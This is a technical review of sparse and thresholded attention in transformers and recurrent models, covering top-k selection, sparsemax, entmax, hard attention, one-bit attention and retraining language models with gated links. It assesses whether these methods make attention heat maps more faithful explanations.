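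For the hidden-fact task, keeping a single position per query was enough, even in a text of a million tokens. Renormalising gives that position a weight of 1, so this is hard attention imposed on a trained model, except that the tokens the model had generated itself kept full attention. However, in these largest runs the model first processed the whole text with full attention, so each stored value vector could already contain information from other positions before the restriction applied. The experiment shows that one position per query can be enough to retrieve a fact, but not whether a model could process the whole text that way.

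Theory helps to explain why word counting needs so many positions. A head with hard attention reads one position, while a head that spreads its weight equally over a string of 0s and 1s computes the share of 1s. Earlier proofs showed that transformers with hard attention cannot decide, for strings of every length, whether more than half of the symbols are 1s. Merrill and colleagues proved that transformers with saturated attention can, and also trained transformers to do it. The parallel with top-k selection is loose, because the positions it keeps still have unequal weights. But both hard attention and top-k selection fail when the answer depends on many positions that each contribute a little. A heat map of the attention weights also has no bright words in these cases.

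### Early and late layers

Models tolerate missing links in some layers better than in others. In *Breaking BERT*, Brahma, Zablotskaia and Mimno (2022) fine-tuned BERT while letting each token attend to only about two others, which removed about 78% of the links on short sentences and 94% on longer ones. They chose the permitted links in advance, either at random or based on grammar, similarity of meaning or closeness in the text, so their experiment did not use the size of the attention weights.

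Restricting attention in the last few layers made little difference. When Brahma and colleagues restricted up to four of the top layers, almost no pattern's results were distinguishable from those of full attention on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. This was the only task with repeated runs. Performance declined faster when they started from the bottom layer. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, training became unstable once more than a few layers had sparse attention, and the model ended up always predicting the most common class. Keeping links to neighbouring words preserved performance best.

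If even random links work well enough in the last layers, the particular weights there can't matter much to the prediction. This is a problem for heat maps, which often show weights from the last layer. But the evidence is indirect, because fine-tuning let the model adapt to the missing links. Without fine-tuning, the model might depend on them more.

*ScalingAttention* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that generate video. Errors accumulate from the earlier layers onwards, so its method keeps more attention links in those layers.

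*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* suggests the opposite. With the total number of positions kept fixed, Llama did better on RULER when $k$ rose steadily from the first layer to the last than when $k$ was the same in every layer. The first layer also had the most evenly spread weights, so a small $k$ drops more of the total weight there than in other layers. The error formula may explain this. If a head averages over many similar values, the few it keeps have nearly the same average as those it drops, so the error is small even when $\delta$ is large. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference between the studies, which also used different models and ways of choosing links.

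### Cut-offs fitted to each head or learned in training

Heads differ in how they spread their weight, so using one cut-off for the whole model is wasteful. *SALE* (2025) sets a separate cut-off for each head of a trained model, without changing the model's parameters. It starts with a high cut-off, such as 0.008, and halves it until the average difference between the head's output and its original output falls below a chosen limit. Each cut-off depends on the values as well as the weights, because the procedure measures the error in the output.

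Other methods learn the cut-offs by training. Li, Ghodrati and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Attention through Gradient-Based Learned Runtime Pruning*, gave each layer a cut-off $\theta$ on its attention scores. A score below the cut-off becomes minus infinity before softmax, so its weight is zero and the others renormalise automatically. A sudden jump of this kind gives training nothing to follow, because a small change in the cut-off usually changes nothing. During fine-tuning, they therefore replaced each score $x$ with a smooth approximation:

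$$x' = \begin{cases} x \tanh\big(s(x-\theta)\big) & \text{if } x \ge \theta\\ c \tanh\big(s(x-\theta)\big) & \text{if } x < \theta \end{cases}$$

With $s = 10$ and $c = 1000$, scores well above the cut-off hardly change and scores well below it become about −1000. A penalty on the number of scores kept prevents the cut-offs from falling so low that they remove nothing. After at most five passes through the training data, average accuracy across 43 language and image tasks was less than 0.2% below that of the original models.

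A cut-off on scores behaves differently from one on weights, because raising every score in a row equally leaves the weights unchanged but can lift many scores above a fixed cut-off. Fine-tuning can therefore move scores to whichever side of the cut-off lowers the training loss. In one of the examples that Li, Ghodrati and colleagues plot, the share of removed scores kept rising in the third pass even though the cut-off had fallen, so fine-tuning must have pushed more scores below it. The zeros in such a model are partly a product of fine-tuning, so they do not show which links the original model could have done without.

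*UNIQUE* (2026) selects the top-k groups of tokens in a trained model without further training, though optional training widens the gap between scores just above and just below the cut-off. *Elastic Threshold Attention* (2026) learns its cut-offs while training a 1.45-billion-parameter language model from scratch. At about 85% sparsity, that model reached the same loss as an ordinary one. This is "soft" sparsity, an average over gates that can take values between 0 and 1, so it isn't a count of exact zeros.

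### Whether a hard limit breaks a trained model

These results seem to conflict with a claim in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025). They write that imposing a hard top-k limit after training "directly breaks model performance", and give this as a reason for retraining models to use fewer links. They don't specify a value of $k$ for this claim, but they had in mind far fewer links than in the other experiments.

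| Model | Tokens in the text | Links kept per query in each head | Share of links kept | Retrained? | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (Ji and colleagues) | Up to 320 | Up to 64 | About 20% | No | At most about 1% lower |
| Llama models, standard benchmarks | About 1,000 | 10 | About 1% | No | Same as full attention |
| Llama-3-8B, RULER | 8,192 | 128 | 1.6% | No | 87.2, against 90.3 |
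| Llama-3-8B, RULER | 8,192 | 2 | 0.02% | No | 70.6, against 90.3 |
| GPT-2 (Draye and colleagues) | 64 | At most 0.14 on average | 0.22% | Yes | Loss 3.50, against 3.48 |
| OLMo-7B (Draye and colleagues) | 512 | At most 2.3 on average | 0.44% | Yes | Loss 2.29, against 2.25 |

Percentages are misleading here because the texts differ so much in length. One per cent of a 131,072-token text is over 1,300 positions, while 0.22% of a 64-token text is less than one. Top-k selection cannot make attention as sparse as it is in the retrained GPT-2, because keeping just one link per query in a 64-token text would keep at least 1.6% of the links. Most queries in most heads of the retrained GPT-2 have no links at all.

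The Llama results agree with those of Draye and colleagues once $k$ is small enough. With two positions per query, the model lost more than a fifth of its RULER score at 8,192 tokens. The smallest $k$ that works depends on the task. One position was enough to find a hidden fact, while counting words needed hundreds or thousands.

The measures of performance also differ. Draye and colleagues measured the loss in predicting every next token, which reflects any shift in the model's probabilities. A multiple-choice benchmark score changes only when the model's top answer changes, so it can miss damage that the loss would reveal.

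Draye and colleagues also object that top-k selection gives every query the same number of links, whether it needs them or not. Even if a head has nothing to gather, top-k selection keeps $k$ positions, and a reader trying to interpret the remaining links might take them to be important. This matters less to designers of faster models, who continue to develop the method. Draye and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, among those who explored it in 2025.

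### What stable accuracy says about the inputs

If a model stays as accurate when all weights below a cut-off are set to 0, it does not need those weights for that task. The experiments zeroed small weights in many heads at once, so this conclusion is stronger than one drawn from erasing a single item, where another item might make up for the loss. It gives some support for ignoring the faint parts of a single head's attention map.

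The results of setting small weights to 0 support attention heat maps less than they seem to, because most of the dispute about heat maps has been over the large weights. Removing a weight of 0.001, which is invisible on a heat map anyway, cannot show whether a word with a weight of 0.4 matters more than one with 0.2. Attention did badly at this kind of ranking in Serrano and Smith's tests. Removing small weights also doesn't show that the remaining ones are influential. Attention sinks, for example, have large weights that would survive any cut-off but may have little influence.

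Stable accuracy is also weak evidence of which words a model used. If a word's weight falls below the cut-off in 80% of BERT's 144 heads, the word can still affect the prediction through the other 29. Pruthi and colleagues' LSTM could still identify gender from pronouns after they had set the pronouns' weights to zero, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the pronouns did not matter.

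Accuracy is also an average, so it can hide changes in individual predictions. Suppose zeroing the small weights turns 4% of answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but the model's behaviour has changed on 7% of the texts. Explaining a particular prediction requires comparing the model's output on that text before and after thresholding, even if the original output was wrong. The accuracy figures above don't provide this comparison. *SALE* comes closer because it limits the change in each head's output, though that limit applies to an average over the text.

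### Thresholding only the displayed map

Some methods threshold only the heat map that people see and leave the model unchanged. This cannot change the prediction, so measuring accuracy does not test whether the thresholding was justified.

Chung and Laletin (2026), in *Regularizing Attention Scores with Bootstrapping*, did this for vision transformers, which divide an image into small square patches and treat them as tokens. Almost every patch receives some weight, and the resulting maps look noisy. To decide which weights to hide, Chung and Laletin estimate how large a weight would be by chance:

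1. They create an artificial image of random pixels whose colours have the same mean and variance as those of the real image.
2. They run the model on the random image and record its attention weights.
3. For each weight in the real map, they compute a p-value, the share of the random image's weights that are larger.
4. They set the weight to zero in the map if its p-value is above a threshold.

They tested the method by pasting a 100-pixel-wide square of noise into photographs and measuring how much of the attention on the square the method removed from the map. With a threshold of 0.3, which they describe as fairly arbitrary, about 10% of that attention remained. They left out images in which the square had attracted unusually high attention, but got similar results when they included some of these. Most thresholds removed a larger share of the attention on the noise than of the attention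 on the rest of the image.

The method therefore removes noise as intended, but a cleaner map is not necessarily a more faithful one. The model did give weight to the noise, and if that weight affected the classification, an accurate map should show it. A map that hides it would be most misleading when someone needs to find out why a model went wrong. This matters a good deal for lung scans, to which Chung and Laletin also applied the method. They measured noise removal but did not test whether the patches left in the map influenced the prediction.

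The choice of random image also matters. A uniform field of noise lacks the edges and textures of a photograph, so an irrelevant but textured background could still receive more attention than the noise and stay in the map.

In *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023) trained transformers to classify sequences of measurements. They combined the attention weights from all heads and layers into one map for each sequence, removed the data points that received little attention, and trained a new model on the rest. Overall, the simplified data were much easier to interpret, and the new model performed similarly to the original.

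This shows that the highly attended points contain enough information for the task, but not that the other points lack such information or that the original model ignored them. Neighbouring measurements in a time series often carry the same information, so a new model could succeed with either group. To test whether the other points are also sufficient, one could remove the highly attended points and train a model on the rest. Schwenke and Atzmueller considered a measure of this kind but decided against it, because the shared information could let a model score well on the remaining points and make an accurate map look wrong.

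## Models trained with sparse or binary attention

When a model trains with some attention weights at exactly zero, the rest of the network can adapt to those zeros, which it can't do when engineers set small weights to zero after training. Researchers have built models that train this way to get heat maps that highlight only a few words, and to fit transformers onto small devices by storing each attention weight in a single bit.

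### Functions that give exact zeros

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed replacing softmax with a function that returns the set of weights closest to the scores themselves:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p}\, \lVert p - z\rVert^2, \qquad p_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

The solution subtracts one number $t$ from every score and replaces negative results by zero:

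$$p_i = \max(0,\; z_i - t), \qquad t = \frac{(\text{sum of the kept scores}) - 1}{\text{number of kept scores}}$$

For scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1, sparsemax keeps the first two positions, so the cut-off is $t = (3.5 - 1)/2 = 1.25$ and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.09. Dropping the smallest softmax weight and renormalising would give 0.62 and 0.38, so sparsemax also leaves a wider gap between the two weights it keeps. The cut-off depends on the scores. With the other two scores fixed, the third position would get some weight if its score passed 1.25. A position gets all the weight if its score is at least 1 higher than every other score.

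Sparsemax can be trained in the usual way because a small change in a kept score changes the weights smoothly. In the example, raising the first score by 0.1 moves 0.05 of the weight from the second position to the first. A small change in the third score has no effect, so this text provides no training signal about whether the third position should get any weight. The position can still regain weight, because the parameters that compute its score also change in response to other positions and other texts.

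Sparsemax has no setting for how many zeros it produces. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, added one. In its simplest form, their function, sparsegen, is

$$\arg\min_{p}\, \lVert p - z\rVert^2 - \lambda \lVert p\rVert^2 \;=\; \mathrm{sparsemax}\!\left(\frac{z}{1-\lambda}\right), \qquad \lambda < 1.$$

A larger $\lambda$ stretches the scores apart, which produces more zeros. Another adjustable function, entmax, has a parameter $\alpha$ and computes

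$$p_i = \max\big(0,\; (\alpha - 1)\,z_i - t\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

with $t$ again chosen so that the weights sum to 1. It approaches softmax as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and equals sparsemax at $\alpha = 2$.

| Function | Score 2.0 | Score 1.5 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Sparsegen, λ = −3 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
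| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These settings alone do not determine the number of zeros in a trained model, because training can make all the scores larger or smaller, which has the same effect as changing $\lambda$.

### Hard attention

Hard attention, which gives one position all the weight, has the same training problem as a cut-off on scores, because a small change usually leaves the selection as it was. The usual remedy is to treat the weights as probabilities during training and to select the top position only when the model makes predictions. If $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label when it sees $x$, the losses for ordinary ("soft") and hard attention are

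$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\log p_y\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j x_j\Big), \qquad L_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_j \alpha_j \log p_y(x_j).$$

The soft loss requires one run of the classifier per example, while the hard loss requires one for every position unless the model samples positions at random.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2023) explains why hard attention also learns slowly. If an image has 20 patches and only one determines the label, each patch has a weight of about 1/20 at the start of training, so 95% of the hard loss comes from predicting the label from irrelevant patches. The classifier hardly improves, and while it is poor, moving weight to the relevant patch barely reduces the loss. With soft attention, the average of the patches contains a little information from the relevant one, which is enough for the classifier to start learning.

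Late in training, the advantage shifts to hard attention. A good classifier can bring the soft loss close to zero while the right patch still has only a moderate weight, so training stops concentrating weight on that patch. The hard loss stays above zero until nearly all the weight is on the right patch. Vashisht and Ramaswamy therefore suggest training with soft attention first and switching to hard attention later.

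### One-bit attention in compressed transformers

A fully binarised transformer uses one bit for each number in its parameters, word vectors and internal activations. Qin, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *BiBERT*, found that binarising BERT in the obvious way disables attention. Binarisation normally replaces a number with 1 if it is zero or more and with −1 otherwise. Softmax weights are always positive, so they all become 1, and every position counts equally.

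Qin and colleagues replaced the softmax with a threshold at zero. Scores of zero or more become weights of 1 and negative scores become 0, so the weights need not sum to 1. During training, they replaced the gradient of this step function with a gradient of 1 for scores between −1 and 1.

Binary attention of this kind is not very sparse. Each entry in the queries and keys is 1 or −1, so a score is a sum of 1s and −1s. Under the paper's assumptions, the score is as likely to be positive as negative, so about half the positions get a weight of 1. Qin and colleagues wanted this result because a bit carries the most information when both its values are equally common.

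The table gives scores out of 100 on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, without extra training data.

| Task | Original BERT | Simple binarisation | BiBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 93.2 | 77.6 | 88.7 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 91.4 | 73.2 | 84.8 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 84.9 | 45.8 | 66.1 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 59.7 | 11.7 | 25.4 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 90.1 | 7.6 | 33.6 |
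| Average over GLUE | 83.9 | 50.4 | 63.2 |

BiBERT is 31 times smaller than BERT and needs 56 times less computation, but even with additional training data it averaged 67.0, against 82.3 for BERT on the same tasks.

Most of this loss cannot be attributed to the attention weights alone, because the rest of the model is binary too. In the simple version, restoring the whole attention block to full precision raised accuracy on SST-2 from 77.6% to 89.1%, more than restoring any other part. But that block also includes the layers that compute the queries, keys and values. Replacing only the all-ones attention weights with BiBERT's 0-or-1 weights raised the QQP score by 1.7 points. The rest of the 11.6-point gain came when Qin and colleagues also changed how the binary model learns to imitate the original one.

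Liu, Oğuz and colleagues (2022) narrowed the gap further with *BiT*, which at best came within 5.9% of the original BERT on GLUE. BiT learns the parameters of its binarising function. They reduced the model's precision to one bit in stages, training each model to imitate one of higher precision.

These models show that a transformer can work moderately well when each attention weight is either 0 or 1. However, such weights make poor heat maps. A map of BiBERT's weights would colour about half the words, all equally, so it could not rank them. Qin and colleagues show that BiBERT's attention pattern looks similar to BERT's on one input, but they did not test whether the selected words influence the prediction.

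### Recovering a decision from the selected words

The most favourable evidence for sparse attention as an explanation comes from *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020), which treats an explanation as a message. A classifier reads a text and makes a prediction, an explainer picks some of its words, and a "layperson" has to guess the prediction from those words alone, without knowing their order. The score is the share of texts on which the layperson's guess matches the classifier's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

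The classifiers were recurrent networks with softmax, entmax or sparsemax attention, and the layperson was a simple linear model trained on the messages. On SNLI, where each example is a pair of sentences, the layperson also received the whole second sentence. Classifiers with sparse attention were about as accurate as those with softmax. On IMDb, for example, accuracy was 91.5% with sparsemax and 91.8% with softmax.

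| Words in the message | SST | IMDb | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.4% | 67.3% | 92.4% | 58.3% | 75.8% |
| Highest gradient × input | 79.4% | 86.3% | 96.5% | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| Highest softmax weights | 84.2% | 93.1% | 97.6% | 81.0% | 78.7% |
| All non-zero sparsemax weights | 85.2% | 93.2% | 95.9% | 83.6% | 82.0% |

Messages in the first three rows had a fixed length of 4 to 10 words, depending on the dataset. Sparsemax messages had no fixed length and averaged 2.6 words on SST and 23.9 on Yelp.

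Attention clearly did better than gradients here. It is less clear whether sparse attention did better than softmax. Treviso and Martins point out that success rates are comparable only between explainers of the same classifier, and the sparsemax rows are for a different classifier, whose decisions may simply be easier to guess. Sparse attention does avoid an arbitrary choice of message length, with about the same success rate.

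Sparsity made little difference when people acted as the layperson, who guesses the classifier's prediction from selected words. Two annotators saw the words selected from each of 200 film reviews as an unordered cloud. Their guesses matched the classifier's prediction 89.3% of the time when they saw the five words with the highest softmax weights, 87.8% when they saw the words with non-zero sparsemax weights, and 73.5% when they saw words selected by gradients.

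Treviso and Martins describe success in this game as a criterion of how plausible an explanation is. They also consider sparse attention more faithful by construction, since the explanation is part of the mechanism that makes the decision. That argument holds for hidden states, because one with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. But the word at that position may still have contributed through the hidden states of its neighbours, as the pronouns did in Pruthi and colleagues' LSTM.

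A message can also reveal a decision without containing the reasons for it. If a classifier put its weight on a comma whenever it had decided on "positive" and on a full stop otherwise, a trained layperson would soon learn to predict every decision. One of Treviso and Martins's results suggests that a milder version of this can happen. They trained an explainer and a layperson together, barred the explainer from using very common words, and showed it the classifier's prediction part of the time. On SNLI, the trained layperson matched the classifier on 93.5% of the examples, but people who saw the same words matched it on only 58.0%, a lower rate than with any other method. The two networks had apparently learned to use words in ways that people could not follow. A classifier with sparse attention is not trained together with a layperson, so the risk is smaller there, but a high success rate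 still does not establish which words caused the decision.

### Agreement with the influence of words

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion. They extended Jain and Wallace's correlation test to sparse models, using the IMDb, SST and 20 Newsgroups datasets. Their classifiers used either a bidirectional LSTM or a small transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer. They measured the importance of each hidden state as well as each word. The table gives the mean correlation between attention weights and gradient importance.

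| Model | IMDb, words | 20 News, words | SST, words | IMDb, hidden states | 20 News, hidden states | SST, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, softmax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

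Sparse attention agreed very well with the importance of hidden states but much less well with the importance of words. Meister and colleagues attribute the difference to the way each hidden state mixes information from many words. They measured how evenly the words of a text influence a single hidden state, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. For the LSTM with sparsemax on IMDb, the value was 0.72, equivalent to about 42 equally influential words in a 179-word review. Identifying a few important hidden states therefore does not narrow the text down to a few important words.

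They also report that attention agrees less with the importance of words as it becomes sparser, but the evidence for this is weaker. They show a steady decline with sparsegen's $\lambda$ only for IMDb. Across all datasets, models and both measures of importance (gradients and leave-one-out), sparsemax agreed less than softmax in seven of twelve comparisons and more in the other five.

Part of the decline may also be arithmetic. Meister and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau_b$, a version of $\tau$ that allows for ties, and sparse attention creates a great many ties, because all the dropped words share a weight of zero. If $k$ of $n$ words have distinct non-zero weights and no two words have the same importance, the highest possible value is

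$$\tau_b^{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{(n-k)(n-k-1)}{n(n-1)}}.$$

With 5 non-zero weights in a text of 100 words, $\tau_b$ cannot exceed 0.31, even if the model has kept the five most important words and ranked them perfectly. Treviso and Martins's sparsemax classifier kept about 13 words of an IMDb review on average. For a review of 179 words, that would limit $\tau_b$ to 0.37, not far above the 0.31 in the table. This is only a rough comparison because the two teams' models may differ in sparsity, but a low correlation under sparsemax is weaker evidence of disagreement than a low correlation under softmax.

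Ties instead inflate the hidden-state figures. In the LSTM, removing a hidden state whose weight is zero changes nothing, so its importance is also zero and the two rankings automatically agree on it. With 5 non-zero weights out of 100, $\tau_b$ would be about 0.98 even if the order of those five were random. The near-perfect agreement in the table is therefore weak evidence that larger sparse weights mark more important hidden states.

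### A contradiction about the spread of importance

Meister and colleagues make one more claim, that the influence on the prediction spreads over more words as attention becomes sparser. Their own numbers suggest the reverse. They report the correlation between $\lambda$ and the spread of gradient importance over the words:

| Model | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
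| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

Meister and colleagues define $\lambda$ so that larger values give sparser attention, which agrees with Laha and colleagues' formula. A negative correlation then means that importance becomes more concentrated as sparsity increases. Meister and colleagues conclude the opposite from the same table, and the version in the conference proceedings repeats both the numbers and the sentence stating that conclusion.

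The sentence may be wrong, the signs in the table may be wrong, or the experiments may have used a $\lambda$ that ran in the opposite direction. The direction is easy to confuse, and a sentence in Laha and colleagues' paper also reverses it, contradicting the paper's own formula. But if $\lambda$ was reversed in all the experiments, the decline in agreement on IMDb would become a rise, which would contradict Meister and colleagues' other claim. The two trends they describe cannot both hold with the numbers as printed. Agreement on IMDb was lower with sparsemax than with softmax in three of four comparisons, which gives some support to the definition of $\lambda$ as printed, and so to the reading that importance became more concentrated.

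Their broader conclusion does not depend on the direction of the trend. The spread of importance was high at every setting of $\lambda$, so they did not find a small set of words that accounted for the predictions at any level of sparsity. Their figures also do not support the suggestion that sparse attention makes hidden states mix more words, since the spread of influence on a hidden state was slightly lower with sparsemax than with softmax in five of six comparisons.

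### Counting how often attention finds the right patch

Unlike these two tests, the task that Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* has a true answer to compare with. Each example consists of nine small photographs. One shows a car, a plane or a bird, and determines the label. The other eight come from seven other categories, such as dogs and ships, and are chosen independently of the label. During training, the model is given the photographs and the label but isn't told which photograph determines the label.

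A "focus" network scores each photograph separately, the scores become attention weights, and a second network classifies the weighted average. Only one photograph contains information about the label, so an accurate model must be using it. One can therefore count how often that photograph has the highest score. Random choice would pick it 11% of the time.

Pandey and colleagues tried averaging the photographs and, separately, averaging features from the sixth layer of the focus network. The last column for each version gives the average number of weights above 0.01.

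| Attention | Photographs: accuracy | Right one found | Weights above 0.01 | Features: accuracy | Right one found | Weights above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 4.2 | 95.1% | 86.2% | 4.7 |
| Softmax with a penalty on spread | 94.8% | 80.0% | 3.5 | 95.4% | 83.6% | 3.6 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 1.9 | 94.2% | 85.5% | 2.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 2.6 | 95.1% | 91.3% | 4.8 |
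| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 1.3 | 74.5% | 86.5% | 1.5 |

The model with softmax attention classified 95% of the examples correctly, but its attention pointed to the wrong photograph in about a fifth of all examples. Sparsemax halved this error when the model averaged photographs but did not reduce it when the model averaged features. Hard attention pointed to the right photograph more often than softmax when the model averaged photographs, but classification was somewhat less accurate. Classification was much less accurate with hard attention when the model averaged features.

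The improvement does not seem to come from sparsity. The penalty on spread made the weights sparser without making them point to the right photograph more often. Spherical softmax, which divides each squared score by the sum of the squares, had the best or nearly the best result in both versions. But in the version with features, it left as many weights above 0.01 as ordinary softmax did.

A model can be accurate while its attention is on the wrong item. Pandey and colleagues reproduced this with points in a plane. In one case, the focus network gave high scores to two of the three classes and low scores to the third. When an example belonged to the third class, most of the weight went to irrelevant points, and the classifier learned to label the resulting average as the third class. It classified every example correctly, but the attention was right only about 67% of the time. In another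 case, the classifier was powerful enough to identify the label from an equally weighted average, so training did little to improve the focus network.

On a larger set of such artificial points, sparsemax again brought no improvement. It found the right point 77.1% of the time, compared with 77.8% for softmax. Pandey and colleagues report that hard attention was 97.3% accurate on this dataset but found the right point only 12.1% of the time. These two figures cannot both be correct, because with hard attention the classifier sees only the selected point, and an irrelevant point cannot help it choose among three equally common labels. Correct guesses from irrelevant points can add at most 33.3 percentage points, so accuracy could not exceed 45.4%. The 12.1% is close to what random choice would give, so the code may have compared the selected point with the wrong position. These figures should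 not count as evidence that hard attention classifies accurately while selecting the wrong points.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy used a stricter measure on similar tasks and on HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts in which people had marked the words that justified the label "hate speech" or "offensive". They measured the share of examples in which the right item had a weight above 0.8 and the correct label had a probability above 0.8. The table gives this share, with accuracy in brackets.

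| Dataset | Soft attention | Hard attention | Soft, then hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 photographs | 37.1% (75.3%) | 37.8% (63.3%) | 59.0% (76.6%) |
| 20 photographs | 23.8% (65.2%) | 1.9% (42.1%) | 38.2% (66.0%) |
| HateXplain, separate word vectors | 4.6% (51.6%) | 2.7% (54.3%) | 21.6% (54.6%) |
| HateXplain, word vectors mixed by self-attention | 9.2% (49.6%) | 23.4% (49.8%) | 24.6% (49.0%) |

All the methods had the same computing time, which puts hard attention at a disadvantage because it learns slowly. Switching from soft to hard attention placed the weights better than using either alone and barely changed accuracy. On photographs from a dataset with 100 categories, however, soft attention alone already placed its weights much better, and the switch only raised the share from 79.2% to 83.2% with 5 photographs and lowered it from 67.0% to 66.8% with 20. In the HateXplain rows, unlike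 the photograph rows, a match shows plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the marked words are the ones people found relevant and a model may classify a post by other words.

### Sparse heads in a summarisation model

The classifiers in these tests were small, and most had a single attention layer. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) used sparsemax in a larger model, a transformer that summarizes news articles and has four layers of eight heads in both its encoder and its decoder. In the encoder, 97% of the attention weights could be zero without harming the summaries. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary, was 38.7, compared with 38.8 for softmax.

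Extending sparsemax to the top layer of the decoder roughly halved ROUGE. Baan and colleagues traced the drop to a single head in that layer, the copy head, whose weights serve as probabilities for copying words from the article into the summary. With softmax in that head and sparsemax everywhere else, ROUGE-1 was 38.3. They suspect that sparsemax interferes with computing the loss or handling rare words. Martins and Astudillo had warned of a related problem when sparsemax produces output probabilities, because a probability of exactly zero for the correct answer makes the usual logarithmic loss infinite. This would happen if the copy head gave zero weight to a rare name and the model had no other way of producing it. The drop is therefore a problem with using sparse weights as output probabilities, not evidence that the decoder needs small attention weights in general.

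Baan and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the sparse heads were easier to interpret. The sparse heads specialised more clearly in names or particular parts of speech. Switching off any one of nine sparse heads significantly changed the quality of the summaries, whereas in the ordinary model only the copy head had this effect. But when a penalty removed heads during training while the model adapted, it could do without 43 of 64 sparse heads, compared with 34 of 64 ordinary ones. Most of the heads that specialised in names or parts of speech were removed. One of the few that remained in the encoder attended almost exclusively to the word "the".

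Switching off a head in a trained model tests whether that model relies on it, while removing heads during training tests whether the task requires them. A model can rely on a head that the task doesn't require. Switching heads off is the more relevant test for explaining a particular model's output, and the sparse heads did better on it.

### Why the studies disagree

Treviso and Martins trained recurrent classifiers with sparsemax on SST and IMDb, as did Meister and colleagues. The hidden states probably mixed information across words to a similar degree in both studies, so their opposite conclusions come mainly from their different tests. A linear layperson only needs words associated with the decision. Even if the hidden state at "dull" carries evidence from the whole sentence, "dull" is usually still a good clue that the review is negative. The correlation test requires much more, a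 ranking of every word by its influence, including influence that reaches the prediction through other positions. Sparse weights are badly suited to that test because the hidden states mix information and because the weights do not rank the dropped words.

Unlike the texts, the photographs are also not mixed with one another before they are scored. The focus network scores each photograph without access to the others, so each weight refers to one input. A single photograph determines the label, so there is no redundant evidence. These conditions are very favorable to attention, but softmax still pointed to the wrong photograph in 14% to 20% of the examples. Removing the mixing therefore does not guarantee a correct attention map, and sparsity corrected the remaining errors only in some versions of the task.

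Sparsemax reduces the number of positions a model attends to, but the hidden state at each position can still mix in information from other words. Tutek and Šnajder's penalty keeps hidden states close to their own words but doesn't reduce the number of attended positions. An experiment could separate the effects of sparsity and mixing by training the same classifiers with and without each method and applying the layperson test and a removal test to all of them.

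## Language models retrained to drop most attention links

The models with sparsemax or hard attention were mostly small and were trained with sparse attention from the start. Draye and colleagues instead retrained two existing language models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo-7B (about 7 billion), until each head kept, on average, less than 0.5% of its attention links. They did this to make it easier to trace how a model reaches its output, not to make the model faster.

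### A gate on every link

Each link gets a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0). The model draws every gate at random, with a probability that depends on the query and the key:

$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad c_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

$\sigma$ converts the dot product into a probability, which is 0.5 when the dot product is 0. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ come from softmax as usual. A closed gate removes a position's value vector from the sum, and the model does not renormalise the other weights. If all the gates for a query are closed, the head's sum is zero.

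The gates use the model's existing queries and keys, so they need no new parameters and retraining can start from the original ones. Random gates disturb the model at first, but Draye and colleagues found that it recovers within a small number of training steps.

Retraining can close gates without changing the attention weights, by lowering all the dot products for a query by the same amount. In the example "truly dull film", the dot products were 2, 6 and 0. The table shows the effect of lowering all three by 4.

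| Word | Attention weight in both cases | Original dot product | Chance that the gate is open | Lowered dot product | Chance that the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truly | 0.114 | 2 | 88% | −2 | 12% |
| dull | 0.844 | 6 | 99.8% | 2 | 88% |
| film | 0.042 | 0 | 50% | −4 | 2% |

The expected number of open gates falls from 2.4 to 1.0. If only the gate for "dull" is open, the output is 0.844 × (−2, 0) = (−1.688, 0), close to the original output of (−1.646, 0.156).

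### A penalty that adjusts its own strength

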